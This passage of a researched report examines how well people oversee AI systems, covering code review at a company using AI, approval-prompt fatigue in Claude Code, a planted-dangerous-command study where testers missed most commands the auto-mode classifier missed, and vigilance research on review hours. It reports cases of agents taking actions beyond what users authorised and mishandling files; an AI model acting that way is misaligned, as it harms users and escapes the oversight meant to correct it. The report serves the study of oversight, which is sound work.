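The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but came to approve about twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of time for detailed review and to have reviewed the rest less closely. Time pressure explains this at least as well as fatigue does, and some reviewers may have relied on the AI review. A reviewer can also approve without comment after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong.

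Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. He and colleagues describe the merge rate, the share of pull requests that the company accepted, as essentially flat, though it drifted from 91% to 85%. They take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They don't claim that human review was as good as before, and the revert rate can't show that it was. It depends on three quantities:

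revert rate = share of changes with a defect × miss rate × share of missed defects that someone later reverts

Suppose 5% of changes have a defect, reviewers miss 40% of these defects, and developers later revert half of the changes with missed defects. The revert rate is 1%. If AI then halves the share of defective changes to 2.5% but reviewers miss 80% of the defects, the revert rate is still 1%, even though reviewers now find 20% of defects instead of 60%.

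The third quantity could also have changed. Developers often repair a defect with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and some defects stay hidden for months. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times and all pull requests 1.8 times, but He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. This is mildly reassuring, but the test can't link a fix to the change that made it necessary. The revert rate may also have stayed flat because the AI reviewers caught defects that people missed.

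Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that people at 224 organisations reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI help closed without an explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones, although pull requests from four of the five agents received more comments on average. A quick merge may be due to a careless reviewer or a small, well-defined change.

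### When a machine has checked first

The company's reviewers increasingly saw code that an AI system had already reviewed. Radiologists have worked in a similar way for years, with software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Kunar and colleagues tested the effect of such marks in laboratory experiments where cancers were rare. Correct marks helped people find cancers, but when the software failed to mark a cancer, people missed it more often than they did without the software. Marks on healthy tissue also led to more false alarms.

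An overall improvement can hide this harm. Suppose a reader working alone finds 70 of 100 cancers. With software that marks 80 of the 100, the reader finds 68 of the marked cancers and 10 of the 20 unmarked ones. Without the software, the reader would have found 14 of those 20. The total still rises from 70 to 78, so the software is worth having, even though it makes the reader worse at finding the cancers it misses.

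One possible cause is that a bright mark draws the eye away from the rest of the image. This can't fully explain the effect, because Kunar and colleagues still found it when the computer displayed a message beside the mammogram instead of a mark. Automation bias may be another cause, and it could also affect people when an AI reviewer passes a pull request without comment, but it's not possible to tell from the company's records whether it did.

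### What an approval rate leaves out

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the approval rate at 97% and concluded that many users were probably approving prompts by reflex.

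A high approval rate isn't evidence of missed errors unless the share of dangerous commands is known. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. For a share p of dangerous commands,

approval rate = 1 − p × hit rate − (1 − p) × false alarm rate

The table shows two imaginary reviewers when 1% of commands are dangerous.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands rejected | Safe commands rejected | Approval rate |
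|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Careless | 10% | 2.9% | 97% |

Anthropic points out that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, so they don't approve everything. But people reject plans for many reasons, including changing their minds about what they want, and a plan contains much more to disagree with than a single command.

### A planted dangerous command

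To measure misses directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the prompt for one harmless command showed a clearly dangerous command instead. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it measured. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. Auto mode, which uses an AI classifier to approve or block actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

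| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them (5%). They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of auto mode's. As with double reading, the second check tends to miss the same items as the first. Having these testers back up auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

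The testers also did worse later in a session, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Among the studies of AI review described here, this comes closest to a vigilance decrement. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers reached 50 prompts or whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command.

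Even if the decline is real, its cause is unclear. The testers may have stopped reading the prompts. Or they may have learned from 50 harmless commands that danger was rare, and so demanded more evidence before rejecting one, as Deese's expectancy theory would predict. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how often the testers rejected safe commands, which Anthropic doesn't report.

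The testers also had little reason to care, since they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so real users may do better. Anthropic published the results in an announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. It was more cautious about replacing people in its earlier article. There it reported a test in which auto mode let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and it advised against using auto mode in place of careful human review of high-stakes systems.

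### Prompts that people can't judge

Some misses would happen even if the user were alert. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent had permission to act without asking, so nobody was checking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script will do.

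These reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often users stop a harmful action. They do suggest that breaks would be a limited remedy, because even a rested user can't judge a script they can't see. A prompt that lists the files a command will delete might help even a tired user.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. The paper attributes repeated approval to habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and warns against treating it as a sign of growing trust. "Approval fatigue" is therefore a loose term, since fatigue is only one of several causes.

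### Watching an agent work

With fewer prompts, people spend less time approving actions and leave the agent to work alone for longer. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session. The user must then take over when the agent is having trouble, possibly after an hour of doing something else. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed watched YouTube while a coding agent worked.

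None of the studies described here planted errors in an AI agent's live activity and counted how many a watcher caught. The case for expecting watchers to catch fewer errors over time rests on Mackworth's test and later research on people who monitor automated equipment. That comparison is plausible for someone who has to watch a log as it scrolls, but weaker for someone who can pause the agent or read the log afterwards.

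### Tiredness from supervising AI

Some workers say that supervising AI tools exhausts them mentally, which the press has called "AI brain fry". Engineers interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described a similar strain. One had to check the AI's results line by line because they were accountable for them, and also felt pressure to produce more because AI made it possible.

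An experiment supports the claim that checking AI takes effort. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased people's workload when they were trying to understand code, regardless of the code's size or their experience. The paper attributes this to people having to understand the code themselves and also compare it with what the AI told them. It argues that operating the tool can't account for all of the load, because the load did not disappear when the tool was removed.

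Neither study shows that tired people miss more AI errors. The engineer who reads every line works harder because they are checking thoroughly, and probably catches more errors than a colleague who finds the work easy. Surveys of exhaustion don't show it either, because they record how people feel and not what they miss. The two can differ widely, as with the confident participants in Dissanayake's study. Exhaustion still matters for the workers themselves, and it may lead to more misses later in the day or week if nobody reduces the load.

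### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities people need to do it well. During a session, they say, a stream of prompts and long records of the agent's activity exhaust people's attention, and over months or years, people who leave the work to agents lose the skill to judge it. They also warn of a feedback loop in which developers train agents on tired users' approvals, and the agents then produce output that is easier to approve without thought.

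Much of their evidence for the decline within a session is indirect. For approval fatigue, they cite Anthropic's earlier article, a working paper, an anonymous website and a 2013 study of people supervising several drones. Some of their examples of people who struggle to stay engaged come from blog posts and an anonymous Reddit comment. For enforced breaks they cite a 2015 laboratory study of vigilance, and for planted errors they cite the research on threat image projection at airports.

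They have more direct evidence that people take shortcuts, citing a 2026 study, also co-authored by Passi, in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its stated plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Participants in Dissanayake's experiment also relied on passing tests. These findings show that people often check agents badly, but not that checking agents made them worse at it.

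Evidence for long-term loss of skill includes a study of doctors performing colonoscopies after getting used to AI help, and one that recorded brain activity while people wrote essays with a chatbot. Such losses, if they occur, differ from a vigilance decrement and from fatigue. A night's sleep wouldn't restore a lost skill, but regular practice without AI might, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it.

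They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than keeping track of an agent's plan while it acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first reply describes the work convincingly, but finding out whether people adapt would require testing the same reviewers repeatedly over months.

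The recommendation to design agents around what people can realistically check doesn't depend on reviewers getting worse over time. Dissanayake's participants missed most silent defects within an hour, and Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

None of these studies measured how the detection of AI errors changes from hour to hour. Dissanayake's sessions were too short, and Anthropic counted prompts instead of minutes. The experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) simulates a day of 18 actions by an AI assistant but takes only about 15 minutes. He et al. followed real reviewers for more than two years but didn't know how many defects there were to find.

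## Whether the findings carry over to AI output, and for how many hours

Nobody has measured how well people detect AI errors from hour to hour, so any limit on reviewing time has to be based on studies of other monitoring and inspection tasks. Researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about how far findings from one task apply to another. Most of the evidence that detection declines in the first half hour comes from laboratory monitoring tasks with faint, very brief signals, and errors in an AI-written report are not faint or brief in the same sense.

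### Signals that stay in view

One argument against applying the findings to AI output is Broadbent's 1971 conclusion that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. According to *The vigilance decrement*, he expected a decline only when items come quickly or signals are brief.

Jack Adams's group at the University of Illinois had tested lasting signals for the US Air Force. *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* (Adams, 1963) describes people who watched a simulated air-defence display for three hours and reported when the letter G beside one of six aircraft changed to an F, which stayed on the screen for 20 seconds. They detected at least 96% of the changes in every condition, with no downward trend. They reacted more slowly as time went on, but the slowing in Adams's experiments was usually less than a second and never more than two. People who also had to make a simple decision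 about each aircraft did not slow down at all, and a second experiment with up to 36 aircraft gave the same result. Performance also did not get worse over ten daily sessions.

Adams concluded that people are surprisingly good monitors for up to three hours. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, however, his participants missed many signals throughout. Adams's report contradicts this for the experiments it covers, although the chapter also cites a later report.

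Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone (1977), in *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, tested 48 men for two hours on a simulated air traffic display. The signal was an altitude reading of 999, which stayed on the screen for up to a minute. The men missed one of 1,920 signals. With four or eight aircraft on the screen, they responded in about three seconds on average and did not slow down during the session. With 16 aircraft, they averaged 7.6 seconds and became slower during the session, mainly because their longest delays grew, while their quickest responses changed little.

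Thackray and colleagues also describe a study by Howell, Johnston and Goldstein in which the average delay rose from 8 to 22 seconds over 100 minutes when the screen was crowded and signals were infrequent. In both studies, the most likely explanation is that people's attention lapsed more often. The signal was still there when their attention returned, so a lapse caused a delay instead of a miss.

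That protection is weaker in AI review. A wrong sentence stays on the screen only until the reviewer approves the report, and nothing about it changes to attract attention. A reviewer whose mind wanders during the fourth paragraph will miss an error there, however long it stays in view, unless they notice the lapse and go back.

### Critics and defenders of the laboratory watch

Thackray and colleagues cite an early critic, Elliott, who noted that realistic simulations of radar and sonar search had never produced the steep early decline. Some showed a slow decline over two hours, but most showed none. By 1976, the relevance of vigilance research to real operations was a theme of an international vigilance symposium, whose proceedings R. R. Mackie edited. By then, about half of the newer studies that applied signal detection theory to vigilance came from industry.

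Hancock (2013) argues in *In Search of Vigilance* that enforced monitoring causes the decrement. If he is right, employees who must approve hundreds of AI outputs a day should be vulnerable to it, because their work is also enforced monitoring. In *On The Nature Of Vigilance*, Hancock (2017) expects vigilance to become more important as automation spreads.

Defenders of the field reply that people doing laboratory vigilance tasks work hard. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) measured workload and stress in a traditional vigilance task and in one designed to encourage mindless responding, and concluded that vigilance is effortful. This counts against the idea that participants stop trying, but it doesn't show that people doing a different task would also miss more signals over time.

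Studies of realistic sentry duty are more relevant. In an experiment by Johnson and McMenemy, soldiers stood in a simulated foxhole for three hours and fired a rifle simulator at pop-up silhouettes. They became slower to detect the targets, and the researchers suggested limiting sentry duty to an hour. *Vigilance* (See, 2014) also applies the laboratory research to sentries. Sentry duty resembles watching an AI agent work, because something may happen at any moment, but it is less like reading the agent's report afterwards.

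In a study by Warm and colleagues that came closer to the length of a reviewer's day, people worked 12 hours a day for three days, alternating four one-hour vigilance tasks with data entry. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that they became more tired, drowsy and strained over each day and over the three days, especially when the vigilance task relied on memory and the data entry was heavy. It reports no fall in detection, and suggests that people worked harder to keep up their performance.

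Researchers have also studied "cognitive" vigilance tasks, which sound closer to AI review than they are. In one task included in the 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, people looked for the digit zero among blurry digits, which requires no understanding of an argument or a program.

More demanding mental work doesn't reliably prevent a decline. Having to make a decision kept Adams's participants from slowing down, but in another of his experiments, having to remember recent numbers did not. Warm's group found that extra mental demands reduced the decrement. Loeb and colleagues found that this worked only up to a fairly low level of demand, beyond which performance got worse and the decrement returned. Checking a contract or a program probably exceeds that level, so interesting work may not keep reviewers accurate all day.

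### The cases side by side

*The Watching*, a review of vigilance research, reports that wartime radar operators' detection fell most when signals were short, rare, faint and simple. Errors in finished AI work may be rare and hard to see, but they are not short-lived, and many are complex. The table compares the main cases with three kinds of AI review.

| Case | How long the target stays | Who sets the pace | Items a minute | Prevalence | Feedback | Need to understand the item | Length of session | Observed change |
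|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock test | Under a second | Machine | 60 | Under 1% | None | No | 2 hours | Hits fell, mostly in the first half hour |
| Airport baggage | Up to 20 seconds | Queue, and partly the screener | About 7 | 1–4% planted, real threats far rarer | On planted threats | Little | Up to 1 hour | Hits fell when workload was high |
| Mammograms | Until the reader decides | Reader | About 1 | Under 1% | Late and partial | Expert recognition | Often over 2 hours | Fewer recalls, cancers found steady or slightly down |
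| Aircraft cracks | Stays | Inspector, within a deadline | Varies | Very low | Rare | Knowledge of the structure | A shift | No data by hour |
| Cervical smears | Stays | Screener, within a legal limit | At most 0.2 | 5–25% | Recheck of some negatives | Expert recognition | Up to a full day | No consistent pattern by time of day, fewer abnormal reports at speed |
| Code review experiment | Stays | Reviewer | About 0.1 | 2 defects in 5 files | None until the end | Yes | Five short files | One of two defects found less often in the last file |
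| Restaurant inspections | Usually stays | Inspector, within a schedule | About 1 visit an hour | 2.4 violations a visit | Unknown | Knowledge of the rules | A day | Citations fell about 4% an hour |
| **Finished AI output** | Until approval | Reviewer, under a quota or backlog | 0.3 at three minutes each | Varies, often unknown | Rare and late | Yes | Up to a full day | No data by hour |
| **AI approval prompts** | Until the user answers | Agent starts, user answers | Irregular | Probably very low | Rare | Often | A work session | Fewer dangerous commands rejected after 50 prompts, but by different people |
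| **Watching an AI agent** | Sometimes seconds | Agent | Irregular, sometimes fast | Unknown | Rare | Yes | Possibly hours | No data |

No earlier case matches the review of finished AI output in every respect. Mammogram reading is similar in pace and feedback, but radiologists recognise a cancer mostly by its appearance, whereas reviewers of AI output have to understand what they are reading. Code review requires the same kind of understanding, but the code review experiment was short and defects were common. Responding to approval prompts and watching an AI work live differ enough from reviewing finished output that a single limit on hours for all "AI oversight" would make little sense.

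### Rarity and pace

The low-prevalence effect is likely to carry over to AI review because it doesn't depend on brief signals and affects experts as well as students. Reviewers will also encounter fewer errors as AI systems improve.

Time on task may also do more harm when targets are rare. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc varied from 2% to 36%, and people reported a smaller share of these targets when they were rarer. During the session, people became a little less willing to report a target (a stricter criterion), especially when targets were rare, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′) stayed the same.

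The size of the effect in AI review is much less certain. Nobody seems to have tested it in proofreading, where finding an error requires understanding the text. Reviewers also get little feedback, and several experiments found no reliable shift in the criterion without feedback.

The effects of pace pressure should carry over as well. Cytotechnologists reported fewer abnormal slides when they sped up, and airport screeners' hit rate fell during high-workload sessions. At the software company that doubled its output with AI, reviewers approved more changes without comment.

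A sudden increase in pace may be worse than a steady fast pace. Krulewitz and colleagues found that people who moved abruptly from a slow event rate to a fast one detected fewer signals than people who worked at the fast rate throughout. A reviewer who waits for several agents to finish and then receives all their work at once faces a similar jump, although the experiment used much simpler items.

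### The half-hour decline

The steep decline in the first half hour is less likely to carry over to reviewing finished work. *Missed signals and the vigilance decrement* reports that detection fell substantially over time at 30 items a minute but stayed high at 15, although people took longer to respond at the slower rate. Even at that rate, people would see 45 items in the three minutes a reviewer might spend on one AI output.

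That comparison treats a whole report as one item. If each sentence counts as an item, someone reading 240 words a minute in 16-word sentences judges 15 items a minute. But the reader can slow down or pause at any point, whereas people on a laboratory watch can rest between items only if the items come at regular intervals. Scerbo and colleagues found that performance was worse when the intervals were irregular. In one set of experiments, longer signals were easier to detect, but the benefit levelled off at about four seconds, and finished work stays on the screen for much longer than that.

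Watching an agent live usually offers none of these advantages, so an early decline is quite possible there.

The mammogram studies also suggest that people can do self-paced work with targets that stay visible for two hours without a steep fall in detection, but they do not show that a reviewer can do so for eight hours. Evidence about longer periods comes mostly from hospital shifts and restaurant inspections, where the time of day or the mix of cases may have affected the results.

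Nobody knows whether tired reviewers start missing errors of meaning sooner than obvious mistakes, or whether fluent AI text makes a long session harder. It is also unclear how much feedback would help. In one of Adams's experiments, people responded faster when they heard how each response compared with their own best average, and the benefit lasted through two later sessions without this feedback. Reviewers of AI output might benefit in the same way, but giving them feedback would require knowing which errors they had missed.

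### Illustration: one error an hour

Suppose a reviewer checks 20 AI outputs an hour, one of which contains an error. The reviewer has an 80% chance of catching the error in the first hour, and that chance then falls by five percentage points an hour until it reaches 50%. These numbers are invented to show how a limit on hours would work.

| Hour | Hit rate in that hour | Average hit rate so far | Expected errors caught so far | Errors caught if hits stay at 80% |
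|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 75% | 77.5% | 1.55 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 70% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 65% | 72.5% | 2.90 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 60% | 70% | 3.50 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 55% | 67.5% | 4.05 | 4.8 |
| 7 | 50% | 65% | 4.55 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 50% | 63% | 5.05 | 6.4 |

The reviewer catches 72.5% of the errors in a four-hour day and 63% in an eight-hour day. Two people working four hours each would catch 5.8 of the eight errors, compared with about five for one person working all eight hours. If the reviewer's hit rate stayed at 80%, splitting the day would make no difference.

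Even when the decline is known exactly, the limit on hours depends on the employer's standard. An employer would stop this reviewer after three hours to keep detection at 70% or higher in every hour, or after five to keep the average at 70%. If nobody else can check the remaining output and the company will release it anyway, the eighth hour is still worth working, because the reviewer would catch half of the errors that would otherwise get through.

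A total for the whole day can't show the decline. A reviewer with a constant hit rate of 63% would also catch about five of the eight errors, but shorter hours would not improve that rate, and the reviewer might instead need better training or more time per item.

The illustration also doesn't include a cause for the falling hit rate. If the cause is time on task, a midday break might restore the rate to 80%, and the same person could then catch 5.8 errors in eight hours. If the cause is fatigue that builds up over the day, a short break would help less.

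### Illustration: errors become ten times rarer

Suppose the AI system improves and errors fall from 10% of outputs to 1%. Because errors are rarer, the reviewer's hit rate falls from 85% to 65%. These figures are also invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 outputs | 100 | 10 |
| Hit rate | 85% | 65% |
| Errors caught | 85 | 6.5 |
| Errors that escape | 15 | 3.5 |
| Review hours per error caught, at three minutes an output | 0.6 | 7.7 |

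The miss rate rises from 15% to 35%, but far fewer errors escape because there are fewer to miss. The system as a whole is therefore safer, at least if the remaining errors are no more harmful than the earlier ones.

Each error caught also takes much more of the reviewer's time, roughly a working day instead of about 35 minutes. Review may still be worthwhile if an error could injure someone or cost millions, but probably not if it would only leave a typo in an internal memo.

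A smaller improvement in the AI system might not reduce escaped errors. If the error rate fell only to 5% and the hit rate still dropped to 65%, 17.5 errors would escape instead of 15. More output could also cancel the gain. With an error rate of 1% and a hit rate of 65%, the number of escaped errors would return to 15 once the company produced about 4,300 outputs instead of 1,000.

### Measuring a limit with seeded errors

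An employer can find out whether its own reviewers decline by planting known errors and comparing the hit rate early and late in the day. The number of seeded errors needed in each period is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

where a is the early hit rate, b is the late one and m is their average. The value 1.96 gives a two-sided 5% test, which finds a difference by chance one time in 20 when none exists. The value 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that the test will detect a real difference of the stated size four times out of five.

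| Fall in the hit rate | Seeded errors in each period | Reviewer-hours in each period, at four seeded errors an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 50% | 38 | 10 |
| 80% to 60% | 81 | 20 |
| 80% to 70% | 293 | 73 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 273 |

A steep decline like the one in the first illustration is therefore fairly easy to detect. Detecting a drop from 80% to 70% takes 293 seeded errors in each period. If the periods are the first and last hours of a shift, this takes 73 shifts, or almost 15 weeks for one person working five days a week. Ten reviewers could finish in about eight working days, but the result would describe the group, not any one reviewer. The calculation assumes independent results, so an employer may need more seeded errors if reviewers differ a lot.

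Seeding four errors an hour among 20 outputs would also raise the error rate to at least 20%, and a reviewer who normally sees 1% would probably catch a larger share of errors than usual. Seeding only 1% of outputs would mean one error every five hours, and the same test would then take about 1,465 reviewer-hours in each period.

Harry Jerison recalled a similar dilemma in vigilance research. The psychologist Donald Norman had suggested changing vigilance experiments so that people would make enough false alarms to analyse, but Jerison worried that this would remove the features that made the task a useful test of sustained attention. An employer could compromise by using a moderate seeding rate over several months and treating the measured hit rates as probably too high. *Vigilance Research Beyond the Laboratory* (2026) gives practical guidance on running studies outside the laboratory.

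Each seeded error should appear early for some reviewers and late for others, so that the late errors aren't simply harder. The employer should decide at random who works a long session and who works a short one, to avoid the self-selection that weakened the airport study. Giving a random half of the reviewers a break before the last hour would help separate the effect of time on task from that of longer-lasting fatigue.

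The test needs outputs that experts have confirmed to be sound, to measure false alarms. It also needs a record of the time spent on each output, to show whether reviewers rushed. Someone must remove every seeded error before the work goes out, including the ones reviewers missed.

Finding no difference between the two periods would not prove that reviewers can work all day without a decline. If they caught 80% of 293 seeded errors in each period, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of 6.5 percentage points to a rise of 6.5 points, so the employer could rule out a ten-point drop but not a five-point one.
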